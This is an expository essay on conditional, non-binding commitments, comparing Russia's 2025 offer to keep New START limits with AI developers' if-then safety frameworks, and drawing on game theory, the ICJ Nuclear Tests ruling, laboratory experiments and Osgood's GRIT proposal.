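# Conditional, non-binding commitments in arms control and AI deployment

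## What a conditional, non-binding commitment consists of

A conditional commitment is a public statement that a party will do something later if a stated condition holds. Governments have made such statements about nuclear weapons since the 1950s, and AI companies have made them about their own products since 2023. Most create no legal duty. The maker, the party that issues the statement, usually judges for itself whether the condition holds and remains free to change its mind. The addressee, the party whose conduct the commitment aims to change or respond to, must therefore judge how far to rely on it.

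### Russia's offer on New START

New START, the treaty the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. According to TASS's *FACTBOX* (2026), it ran until 5 February 2026, and the two governments had already used its single five-year extension. On 22 September 2025, President Vladimir Putin told Russia's Security Council that Moscow would keep to these limits after the treaty expired if certain conditions were met.

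In a few sentences of the Kremlin's transcript, *Meeting with permanent members of the Security Council* (2025), Russia promises to keep observing New START's "central quantitative restrictions" for one year after the treaty expires. This covers much less than the treaty did. Under New START, each side inspected the other's bases, and the two exchanged more than 25,000 notifications of weapon movements, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). But Russia closed its sites to inspectors in August 2022 and suspended the treaty in 2023, so by the time of the offer the numerical limits were about all that was left to preserve.

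The condition requires the United States to act "in a similar spirit", which presumably means staying under the same caps, and to refrain from steps that would upset the balance of deterrence. Analysts can make a reasonable attempt to check the caps using satellite images, but almost any step could be said to upset the balance of deterrence. Putin singled out the expansion of American missile defences, including interceptors in outer space, and the United States had already announced plans for such interceptors under the name Golden Dome.

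The offer relies on unilateral assessment, meaning that its maker, Russia, alone decides whether the United States has met the condition. Putin told "the relevant agencies" in Moscow to watch American activity closely. New START had a joint commission for disputes over compliance, but the offer has no such body.

Putin also kept a good deal of reserved judgement, meaning the freedom to interpret, delay, revise or drop the promised act. He called the limits "voluntary self-limitations" and said that Russia would decide later, after a "careful assessment of the situation", whether to uphold them. In the same speech he mentioned that Moscow had just ended another moratorium (a declared, usually revocable suspension of an activity) on deploying ground-launched short- and intermediate-range missiles. The expiry date is not firm either. The year ends on 5 February 2027, but a month after the speech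 the Foreign Ministry official Vorontsov (2025) told a United Nations committee that the two sides could observe the limits "at least for one year".

Washington never formally accepted or rejected Putin's proposal for parallel restraint without a treaty. A White House spokesperson called the offer "pretty good", as Liang (2025) reported in *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*. In November, an interviewer asked Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov whether Moscow had proposed a meeting about it, and he replied that the initiative "speaks for itself", according to CISAC's *Getting the Most Out of New START Before It Expires*. President Donald Trump told *The New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires," a remark reprinted in the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). On the day New START expired, he posted that American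 experts should work on a new and modernized treaty instead of extending a badly negotiated one. The next day, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said that an extension would not have benefited the United States because a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense, as Fox News reported in *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Trump's and DiNanno's remarks were about extending the treaty, which was not what Putin had proposed.

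Russia meanwhile changed its position twice. In the week the treaty expired, the Foreign Ministry said that Russia no longer considered itself bound. The Moscow Times' *Lavrov Says Russia Will Stick to Nuclear Weapons Limits if US Does* (2026) noted that Lavrov backtracked on 11 February. He told parliament that the moratorium would last as long as the United States stayed within the limits, and that Russia would rely on its own analysis of American military policy. That version, reported in PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits as long as the U.S. does*, is simpler than Putin's and mentions neither missile defence nor a one-year term. Russia had changed the terms of its own commitment while the United States stayed silent.

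It is hard to tell from outside how well the two sides have kept to the limits since then. In a contribution to the United Nations study by Bidgood and Revill (2026), *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, the Moscow researcher Dmitry Stefanovich judged in March that Russia still seemed to be observing its offer "to some extent". Expert estimates cited by Fox News give each country about 1,700 deployed warheads. The treaty allows this total because it counts a heavy bomber as a single warhead, however many weapons it can carry. Some in Washington are pressing for more warheads. The Atlantic Council's *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* (2026) recommends roughly 2,400 operationally deployed warheads in the near term. At the end of October Balzer (2026), in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, was still arguing that the administration would be right to upload, which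 means putting extra warheads on missiles already in service.

Talks have made little progress. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal in February to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments discussed a successor. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said the same in October, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026), and Putin was still waiting for a reply to his proposals. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and China's President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement laid out no steps toward limits, and Putin himself said that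 it would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). As of December 2026, the promised year has two months left.

### The same form in AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Developers build these models largely by scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Release, or deployment, means letting people use the model. A company can offer access through its own servers, or it can publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. It can't recall the weights once it has published them. A safety framework is a company's published policy on when dangerous capabilities call for safeguards, delay or a halt.

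Most AI safety frameworks grew around the if-then commitment, an idea that Holden Karnofsky helped develop and described in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The developer names a dangerous capability, X, and the mitigations, Y, that any model with X would need. If a model reaches X before Y is ready, the developer delays deployment or development until Y is ready.

In Karnofsky's example, a model can give a malicious person enough step-by-step help that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He calls this ability a tripwire; the more common name now is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stronger measures apply. Once a model reaches it, the developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such help, and must store the weights where terrorists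 would be highly unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it, until it can. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs.

This has the same parts as Putin's offer, but their content differs. The promised act is the mitigation, with delay as the fallback. The condition is a fact about the maker's own product and doesn't require any action by a rival, although some later company promises, including Anthropic's, do depend on what competitors do. There is usually no expiry date. The addressee is also less clearly defined, and may be regulators, customers, other developers or the public.

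The company normally judges whether the condition has been met, but it can't observe this directly. A conclusive test would give novices a laboratory and the model and see whether they manage to build the weapon, with a control group working without the model. Nobody can run that test, so developers ask the model easier things, such as biology and chemistry questions, and reason that a model that fails those is still some distance from the threshold. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that the promised measures start when tests indicate that the model is near the threshold.

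The companies differed from the start in how much judgement they reserved for themselves. In the 2024 versions that the Carnegie Endowment primer compares, OpenAI allowed deployment only of models that it rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, and further development only of those rated "high" or lower. Google DeepMind listed its thresholds and possible safeguards but left itself free to decide case by case which safeguards to apply at each threshold. An outsider could, in principle, catch OpenAI breaking its rule, but it would have been much harder to show that Google DeepMind had broken a commitment.

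### What it is not

A threat has the same form as a conditional commitment, "if you do this, then I will do that", but it promises harm. A threat that works never has to be carried out, whereas the maker of a conditional promise has to deliver once the other side has done its part, which is just when the maker may want to reconsider. One speech can contain both, as when Putin offered restraint and also said that Russia would "respond appropriately" if American missile defences went ahead.

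A treaty legally binds both sides and usually sets out how to withdraw. New START required a withdrawing government to give three months' notice and state the extraordinary events behind its decision, whereas Putin's offer can be withdrawn without notice. In a contract, the parties exchange promises, and a court can make a party that breaks its promise pay. A conditional, non-binding commitment requires no promise from the addressee. The United States could satisfy Lavrov's condition for its own reasons, without accepting or mentioning it.

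The line between conditional commitments and unconditional unilateral acts is less clear. The United States clearly acted alone in 1969, when it gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. But Bidgood and Revill define unilateral initiatives as measures that reduce or eliminate arsenals "without necessarily demanding reciprocal action", and the word "necessarily" leaves room for some mixed cases. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests from 6 August 1985 until 1 January 1986 regardless of what the United States did, and promised to continue the pause if the Americans stopped testing too. Only the extension was conditional, while the first five months were a first step, meaning an act of restraint taken before the other side has done anything in return.

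### Why anyone chooses it

A conditional, non-binding commitment can be made faster than a treaty. New START took ten months to go from signature to entry into force because both countries had to ratify it, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Putin needed no vote to make his commitment. New START also could not be extended again, because its text allowed only one extension and the parties had already used it.

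Flexibility is the other attraction. Bidgood and Revill note that each government can tailor its own measures, which helps when the two arsenals differ. They find that states also turn to unilateral measures when distrust rules out joint action, or when domestic pressure to act is high. A leader can respond to that pressure without asking a legislature to give anything up. Acting alone also has drawbacks. The other side may dismiss the gesture as propaganda, there is usually no agreed way to check it, and the government can reverse it as quickly as it adopted it.

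Karnofsky's main argument for if-then commitments in AI is that people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who doubt they will ever arrive can sign the same one. The first group expects it to produce real safeguards before long, while the second expects it to require little more than some testing. He also hoped that voluntary promises would serve as prototypes for regulation, letting companies find out which rules are workable before a government wrote them into law. Both arguments depend on signatories taking the condition seriously when it is met, and a sceptic who signed because the condition looked remote may not do so.

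### What "non-binding" means

A commitment is non-binding when breaking it violates no legal obligation. A party that breaks it may lose credibility or provoke the other side into dropping its own restraint, but nobody can take that party to court or claim a remedy for the breach. A state's commitment can be binding even without a signed agreement, because a government can bind itself legally through a spoken statement alone.

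The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's judgment of 20 December 1974 in the *Nuclear Tests* cases. Australia and New Zealand had sued France to stop its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and did not appear. During 1974, the French president, foreign minister and defence minister said at press conferences, on television and at the United Nations that that summer's atmospheric tests would be the last and that France would move its testing underground. The Court held, by nine votes to six, that these statements bound France and that it therefore had nothing left to decide.

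The Court held that a public declaration binds a state if the state intends to be bound, and that this intention is to be found in the words and the circumstances. Nobody has to accept the declaration, reply to it or give anything in return. The Court added that judges should read such statements restrictively, since governments do not give up their freedom of action lightly. Whether France intended to be bound is open to doubt. Judge Federico de Castro, one of the six dissenters, thought the French government regarded its statements as political ones about its own defence. But the majority found that France had addressed the whole world in terms on which other states could rely, and it refused to read into those terms an arbitrary power to reconsider.

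In 2006 the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law, condensed this and later cases into ten Guiding Principles on unilateral declarations. A declaration can bind a state if the state makes it publicly and shows the will to be bound. The speaker must have authority to commit the state, which heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have by virtue of their office. The terms must be clear and specific, and any doubt counts against an obligation. A state may not revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on the declaration's terms for revocation, how far others have relied on the declaration and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

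Putin's offer meets this test in three respects: he made it in public, a president can commit Russia, and the numbers are clear enough. It fails on intention, because a government that calls its limits voluntary and announces that it will decide later whether to keep them shows that it doesn't regard itself as bound. The condition alone would not have made the offer non-binding, since a state can bind itself to do something if something else happens. Most conditional offers fall outside the *Nuclear Tests* rule because the state reserves its judgement. France had said nothing about changing its mind, so the Court could decline to imply a right to do so, whereas Putin claimed that right explicitly.

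An offer that invites reciprocation, an answering act of restraint by the other side, faces a further obstacle to being legally binding. In 1986 a chamber of the same Court ruled that Mali was not bound by its president's statement that the country would accept a mediation commission's findings on its border with Burkina Faso. The chamber reasoned that France in 1974 could hardly have shown an intention to be bound except by declaring it, whereas Mali and Burkina Faso could have signed an ordinary agreement with each other but had not. The United States and Russia have been signing arms agreements since 1972, so when one of them makes a statement instead, a court has good reason to suppose that it did not intend to be bound.

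This law covers only states. An AI company that announces an if-then commitment is subject to domestic law through its contracts, rules against misleading customers or investors, and, in the few American states that have them, statutes on safety frameworks. Where none of these applies, the company can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes.

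## Deciding whether such an offer can change what the other side does

A conditional commitment can influence the other side only if that side's best choice depends on what it expects the maker to do. Game theorists study this with a simplified model in which two parties each choose whether to hold back or race, without seeing the other's choice. The parties might be governments deciding whether to add warheads, or companies deciding whether to train a more dangerous model.

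### Two games that look alike

The numbers below show how much a party values each outcome, given its own choice (the row) and the other side's choice (the column). The table is the same for both parties.

| | Other side restrains | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers joint restraint but wants to hold back only if the other does. Economists often call it a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Joint restraint is stable, because a party that switched to racing would drop from 4 to 3. Joint racing is also stable, because a party that held back alone would drop from 2 to 0.

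Suppose a party thinks the other side will restrain itself with probability p. Restraint then yields 4p on average, and racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Restraint does at least as well when 4p ≥ 2 + p, so a party should restrain itself only if it thinks p is at least 2/3. A party that has no idea what the other side will do, and sets p at 1/2, should race.

An offer therefore helps only if it raises the addressee's estimate above that threshold. Raising it from 20 to 60 percent builds trust but doesn't change the addressee's choice, while raising it from 60 to 70 percent does. The threshold also depends on the stakes. If restraining alone had a payoff of −4 instead of 0, the threshold would rise to 6/7. A maker can thus improve its chances by making the promise more believable or by reducing what the addressee would lose if the promise failed.

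If the payoff for racing against a restrainer rises from 3 to 5, the expected payoff from racing is 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from restraint for every possible p. Even a side that is certain of the other's restraint gains 1 by racing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would each get from joint restraint. A non-binding promise can't help in a single play, because it works by changing p, and no value of p makes restraint worthwhile. The side making the promise also has no reason to keep it. Repeated dealings can help, because a side that cheats risks losing later cooperation.

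The problem is worse when one side prefers joint racing to joint restraint, a situation political scientists call Deadlock. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, found an example in the disarmament talks of 1955. By May of that year the Soviet Union and the United States were close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty, yet the talks failed. Evangelista concluded from declassified American documents that Washington did not want an agreement at the time. If so, even a fully believable Soviet promise would have made no difference. An outside observer could easily have mistaken the problem for a lack of trust.

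### Aumann's objection

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that promises fail even in the assurance game, the one remaining case where they might work. A party that means to restrain gets 4 if the other side restrains and 0 if the other side races. A party that means to race gets 3 if the other side restrains and 2 if the other side races. Whatever a party means to do, it does better if the other side restrains, so it will promise restraint if it thinks a promise might help. The other side therefore can't tell from the promise what the party intends. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement on the better outcome "conveys no information about what the players will do".

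Promises of this kind are cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect either side's payoffs. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests for whether to believe such a message. A message is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has a reason to do what it announced. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A promise of restraint fails both tests in the prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game it is self-committing, since a party that expects the other to show restraint does best by doing the same, but it isn't self-signaling.

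Farrell and Rabin accepted the logic of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would still help a good deal in bringing about the better outcome. Farrell had earlier suggested that Aumann's argument is compelling if the speaker chooses what to do before deciding what to say. But a speaker who is still undecided, and who expects the listener to believe the promise, does better by keeping it (4) than by breaking it (3), so the promise can be self-fulfilling.

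Aumann's objection also depends on the difference between the 3 and the 2 in the table. If a party that raced got 2 whatever the other side did, a party that meant to race would have no reason to lie. Arms races and commercial races seldom work like that, because a rival that has stopped is usually easier to beat than one that is still racing.

### What people did in the laboratory

Charness tested the dispute at a university in Barcelona with 252 participants, nearly all of them undergraduates. They played ten rounds in changing pairs and earned about $10 on average. In the main version, one member of each pair marked their intended choice on a slip of paper, the other read it, and then both chose. Charness used three sets of payoffs, one with exactly the 2/3 threshold of the example above and two that required more confidence, up to 7/8. Some participants played without messages, some senders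 had to choose before writing their message, and a control group played a prisoner's dilemma.

| Version | Senders who promised the cooperative choice | Pairs in which both made it |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance game, message then choice | 95% | 86% |
| Assurance game, no message | – | 16% |
| Assurance game, choice then message | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message then choice | 79% | 2% |

When the message came first, 282 of the 315 promises to cooperate ended with both players cooperating, and the rate was about the same under all three sets of payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma group, senders kept only about 10 percent of their promises, and receivers, who evidently expected this, cooperated after about 9 percent of them. The senders' low rate rules out the explanation that people simply feel bound by what they have written.

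The version in which senders chose first supports Farrell's point. Two of the six groups cooperated almost throughout, two fell to almost no cooperation, and two stayed mixed. On the strictest statistical test, Charness found no significant difference between this version and the one without messages, though looser tests showed a small benefit. Anyone weighing a government's or company's promise should therefore ask whether the speaker has already decided what to do. A promise of possible restraint from a government that has just funded a ten-year building programme deserves less trust than the same promise from one that is still deciding.

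An earlier experiment produced results much closer to Aumann's view. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) had 160 volunteers in Manchester play one of two nearly identical games. In the versions with communication, both players announced their intentions at the same time by computer. In one game, the safe choice paid the same whatever the other player did, so nobody had a reason to mislead. Players reached the best joint outcome 70 percent of the time with communication and 2 percent without it. In the other game, a player who chose safely still gained if the partner took the risk, which is the feature Aumann's argument needs. Players reached the best outcome only 18.5 percent of the time with communication and 5.5 percent without it. Even when both players had announced the cooperative choice, fewer than half of their subsequent choices were cooperative.

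Charness then ran that second set of payoffs in Barcelona with one-way written messages, and 84 percent of pairs reached the best outcome. The payoffs alone can't explain the gap. It may come from having one speaker instead of two, from using paper instead of a screen, or from differences between the two groups of students, and Charness did not settle which. Aumann was wrong that such talk must be empty, but how much it achieves seems to depend on details that nobody has isolated.

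Applying these results to arms control or AI takes some caution, because the students played for only a few dollars and announced an unconditional intention ("I intend to play B"). The addressee learns less from a conditional commitment, because the maker's action still depends on what the addressee does.

### Doubt about what the other side wants

The students could also see each other's payoffs, whereas governments and companies have to guess whether a rival is playing an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how even a little doubt about this can do great damage. In its model, two states decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. A state that refrains while the other builds suffers a large loss, d. A state that builds incurs a cost, c, which only it knows and which can be political and moral as well as financial.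 It also gains a small advantage, μ, if the other has not built. A state whose cost is lower than μ builds whatever it expects the other to do. Every other state would prefer that neither built, but would rather build than be left behind.

Suppose d is 12, μ is 0.1, and c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. Then only 1 percent of possible opponents are aggressive enough to always build. But a 1 percent risk of losing 12 makes building worthwhile for any state whose cost is below about 0.22, so about 2.2 percent of states will build. Knowing that, states with costs up to 0.36 will build too, which raises the share to 3.6 percent, and the next step raises it to 5.3 percent. After seventeen steps of this reasoning every state builds, even though in 98 of every 100 pairs both states would have preferred that neither did.

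The general requirement, which Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition, is that F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the probability that the opponent's cost is c or less. If the condition holds, an arms race is certain, however small μ is. Arming keeps spreading only if there are enough states slightly less aggressive than the last ones to arm. If such states are rare enough, the spread stops and some states may hold back. The spread also can't happen if both sides know for certain what one of them wants and how strongly.

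Talk can stop the spread if both the most peaceful states and the toughest ones say that they are doves. Most states are "normal", meaning that they have high costs and little wish to arm, and they say that they are doves. The "very tough" states, which include those that always build, say the same because they want the other side to stay unarmed. Only the "fairly tough" states in between say that they are hawks. They care most about matching the other side's choice, and the hawkish message removes any doubt about what that choice will be. Baliga and Sjöström prove that a simpler arrangement, in which peaceful states say that they are doves and tougher ones say that they are hawks, always ends in a race.

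Two self-declared hawks then both refrain, since each knows that the other is not one of the states that always build. A hawk and a dove both build. Two doves usually refrain, but a very tough state that has declared itself a dove will build while its partner is unarmed. The arrangement works because the fairly tough states no longer declare themselves doves. They were the next link in the chain, and without them a normal state has little reason to fear another dove. If the states that always build are rare enough, the probability of a race falls from one to almost zero.

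This partly answers Aumann by showing that a peaceful message can carry information if some speakers have a reason to send a hostile one. But the result shows only what talk can achieve, because the same model has other stable outcomes, including one in which the states avoid a race only about half the time and another in which everyone ignores the messages. No arrangement of this kind can expose the most aggressive states before they act, since they gain by posing as doves. Baliga and Sjöström cite Hitler, who signed a naval accord in 1935 limiting the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one and did not intend to keep it.

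### Signals that cost something

If the worst parties can always copy the words of an offer, its maker may have to add a costly signal, which is an act that a party without the claimed intention would lose too much by copying. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built an account of trust between states around this idea. In his 1997 model, as Baliga and Sjöström describe it, states are either greedy or interested only in security, and their early decisions about arming can show which they are. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Kydd calls a state trustworthy if it would rather return cooperation than exploit it, as in an assurance game, and untrustworthy if it would rather exploit it, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

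A signal that lowers its sender's payoff doesn't necessarily show that the sender is trustworthy. In the two games above, suppose that the addressee will restrain if it sees the signal and race if it doesn't. A trustworthy maker gains 2 from being believed, because it gets 4 instead of 2. An untrustworthy maker gains 3, because it can race against a restrainer and get 5 instead of 2. If sending the signal lowers both makers' payoffs by the same amount, the untrustworthy maker will send it whenever the trustworthy one would. The signal separates them only if it lowers the trustworthy maker's payoff by less than 2 and the untrustworthy maker's by more than 3.

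Some acts of restraint require a smaller sacrifice from an honest party than from a dishonest one. Scrapping weapons that are useful mainly for a surprise attack is a small sacrifice for a state that never planned one and a large sacrifice for a state that did. Kydd interprets several of Gorbachev's concessions in the late 1980s this way, including his cuts to Soviet forces in Europe. A conditional offer by itself doesn't distinguish honest parties from dishonest ones, because both give up almost nothing until the other side acts.

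### "I will if you will"

Suppose both parties are trustworthy and each announces, "I will restrain if you will." Both keep their word if both restrain, but they also keep it if neither does, because then neither condition is met. The promises therefore do not favour the best outcome, both sides restraining, over the second-worst, neither side restraining. In practice, each side waits for the other to go first, and each can truthfully say that the other is holding things up.

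Promises of this form therefore tend to preserve whatever the parties are already doing. When Lavrov restated Russia's New START offer in February 2026, both countries had been observing the limits for years. If both had made such a promise, they would have stayed within the limits, and Russia's promise combined with American silence seems to have had much the same effect for a while. Leading AI developers, by contrast, are already racing, so promises with the same wording leave them racing until one of them slows down first.

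Binding commitments can remove the deadlock. In *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet studied players who can hand their decision over to a device with fixed instructions, which can depend on the device the other player has chosen. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma above choose a device that restrains when the other device has the same instructions and races otherwise, each gets 4. A player who swaps it for any other device faces a rival that races, and gets at most 2. Neither gains by swapping, so joint restraint is stable even in this game, where ordinary promises are useless. More generally, the theorem shows that in any two-player game, voluntary commitments of this kind can support every achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure on its own.

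The waiting problem eases because each device responds to the other side's existing commitment instead of its future conduct. Committing first is also safe, since the device races against any side that hasn't made the matching commitment. Both sides may still race if neither commits, but neither has to risk being the only one to hold back.

A treaty that takes effect only once both sides have ratified it, as New START did, shares part of this design. But the theorem assumes that nobody can override the device, and no court or police force makes an arms treaty that binding. Baliga and Sjöström class treaties without an enforcement authority as pure cheap talk. That seems too strong for a treaty with inspections and a notice period, but legal duty alone doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumption.

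Companies can enforce their contracts in court, but competition law restricts what rivals may agree to, or even discuss. Farrell and Rabin note that antitrust law discourages competitors from talking to each other about prices. They think this is right, because such talk may help firms collude even when it isn't self-signaling. In September 2026, it was still unclear whether enforcers would let AI companies coordinate a slower pace, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

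### Hassabis's answer at Davos

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, made an unusually clear conditional statement about AI. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him about proposals for a pause that would give regulation and society time to catch up. She asked whether he would advocate for one if he knew that every other company and every country would pause. "I think so," he replied, according to a transcript published by the podcaster Liron Shapira, who campaigns about the dangers of AI. Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* reported that Hassabis went on to describe his long-held hope for an international body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, in which the world's best researchers would take the final steps towards human-level AI together.

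If Hassabis's yes was sincere, it rules out Deadlock for him personally, because someone in Deadlock prefers a joint race to a joint pause and would have to lie to say yes. It doesn't show whether he is in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Someone in an assurance game would honestly say yes, because a joint pause is the best outcome of all. Someone in a prisoner's dilemma could also honestly say yes, because a joint pause is worth 4 and a joint race only 2, and still plan to cheat once the others had stopped. The answer therefore doesn't show whether Google DeepMind would hold back while its rivals did, which is what those rivals would need to know.

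Chang also asked Hassabis to suppose that everyone else would certainly pause, but the practical problem is what to do when that is much less likely. Hassabis did not say how sure he would have to be, though he said that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. That condition is very demanding. If a pause needs ten other parties, they decide independently and a single holdout ruins it, each must be about 96 percent likely to join for the chance of all ten joining to reach 2/3.

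Hassabis gave up very little by saying this. Nonzero called it "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expected the other players to agree soon. He offered to advocate for a pause, not to carry one out, and he didn't name a date, a length or a model that Google DeepMind would hold back. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said much the same at another Davos event, that slowing down would be better for the world but was unrealistic given geopolitics. Both rivals had said they would welcome a joint slowdown, but neither had a reason to move first.

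The statement carried some risk for Hassabis, because other people could hold him to it. In July 2026 Google DeepMind's frontier policy development lead answered an OpenAI employee's support for a coordinated slowdown with a meme mocking people who call for a pause. Shapira complained that this left everyone unsure whether Hassabis spoke for his company. A joke on a personal account is weak evidence of company policy, but the uncertainty was real. Hassabis had described his own view, and Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose leadership would presumably have a say in any pause.

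He made a more specific proposal that same month. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reported that he wanted an American standards body to receive new models 30 days before launch. If it found major risks, the leading laboratories could coordinate a slowdown. This replaces the condition that the whole world agree with a finding that an outside body could actually make. The offer is also somewhat harder to make insincerely, because a company that wanted no slowdown would be inviting inspectors who might recommend one. By mid-September the four biggest AI laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), so rivals no longer had to guess whether the others would at least agree publicly.

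## Choosing between a first step and an offer to follow

A party that wants joint restraint can promise to follow if the other side goes first, or it can go first. If both sides only promise to follow, neither moves, so one may have to take the first step and risk letting the other pull ahead. The best-known plan for keeping that risk small came from Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois.

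### Osgood's rules for going first

Osgood set out his plan in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) and called it Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. He thought the United States and the Soviet Union were each doing nothing while pressing the other for concessions. He wanted one of them to start an arms race in reverse, with small conciliatory acts in place of new weapons. The *Clinton St. Quarterly* (1987), a Seattle magazine, printed six of his rules.

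In Osgood's proposal, one side picks a step the other isn't expecting and announces it publicly before taking it. It presents the step as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension and invites the other side to respond in some form. It then carries out the step on schedule, even if the other side has promised nothing, and it favours steps the other side can check for itself. If the other side responds, the next step can carry more risk. If it doesn't, the first side keeps taking small steps for a considerable time, even when a crisis breaks out elsewhere. The steps should range over science, trade, culture and law as well as weapons. The first side also has to be sincere, because Osgood expected allies and enemies alike to see through a pretence.

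GRIT combines an unconditional first step with a conditional commitment to do more. Throughout, the initiator keeps enough nuclear and conventional force to answer an attack. In an article on GRIT, Bidgood notes that Osgood's 1980 version has ten criteria and puts much more emphasis than earlier versions on protecting the initiator if the other side takes advantage.

The assurance game from the previous section shows why a small step can make sense when a large one doesn't. Suppose each side gets that game's payoffs every month, and the race will last another 24 months. One side holds back for two months while the other races, so the first side gets 0 in that time. If the other side then follows, both get 4 a month for the remaining 22 months, or 88 in total. If it doesn't, the first side goes back to racing at 2 a month and ends with 44. If both sides had raced throughout, each would have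 got 48. The first side therefore ends up 4 worse off if the step fails and 40 better off if it works, so the step is worth taking if the chance that the other side follows is at least 1 in 11. A side that had to choose once for the whole 24 months would need to be two-thirds sure of the other's restraint, as before.

The example assumes that a two-month delay does no lasting harm. In a race where a small lead keeps growing, or where the first to finish takes everything, the loss could be far greater than 4. If the plan works, the steps also get bigger, and so does the reward for cheating. The political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, whom Bidgood cites, objects that nothing in GRIT ensures that a partner who proved trustworthy on small matters will stay so on larger ones. An untrustworthy state might reciprocate several small steps to exploit a big one.

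### What the experiments found

Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, reviewed the laboratory evidence for GRIT in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1978. In a typical experiment, a student played many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a partner who was secretly following the experimenter's script. The partner might announce a cooperative move before a round and then make it, or announce it and do something else. Psychologists could test Osgood's rules more or less one at a time by changing the script.

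Lindskold concluded that the evidence supported the main rules. Players cooperated more when the partner announced cooperative moves in advance, and they came to trust a partner who made conciliatory moves repeatedly. Equal power also helped protect the conciliatory side from exploitation, which fits Osgood's advice to keep the means to retaliate.

These results are compatible with the Barcelona experiment, in which promises in a prisoner's dilemma were almost worthless. The students in Barcelona changed partners every round, so nobody could build up a record of keeping promises or punish a partner who broke them. GRIT relies on the same two parties meeting repeatedly, and on the first of them doing what it said it would do.

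The experiments are weak evidence about governments. A student sees exactly what the partner did in the last round, decides alone, and loses very little if the partner cheats. A government may learn about a hidden programme years late, and it has to persuade its generals, legislators and allies. The scripted partner could also stay conciliatory for as long as the experimenter liked, whereas a president who gets no response has to defend the policy at home. The experiments make it plausible that Osgood's sequence of moves can build trust between people, but they can't show how long a government should persist or how much it can safely give up.

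### Kennedy's suspension of atmospheric tests

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, President John F. Kennedy declared that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He added that the declaration was no substitute for a formal treaty but might help achieve one.

The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, responded five days after the speech by ordering a halt to the production of strategic bombers, according to the Clinton St. Quarterly. Within ten days, the two governments agreed on a hotline between their capitals. Moscow also agreed not to test in the atmosphere while negotiators worked on a treaty. On 5 August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Matthew Bunn's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (Belfer Center,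 2013) also lists reciprocal reductions in defence budgets, in troops in Central Europe and in the production of nuclear material for weapons. Some of the later steps came under Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson.

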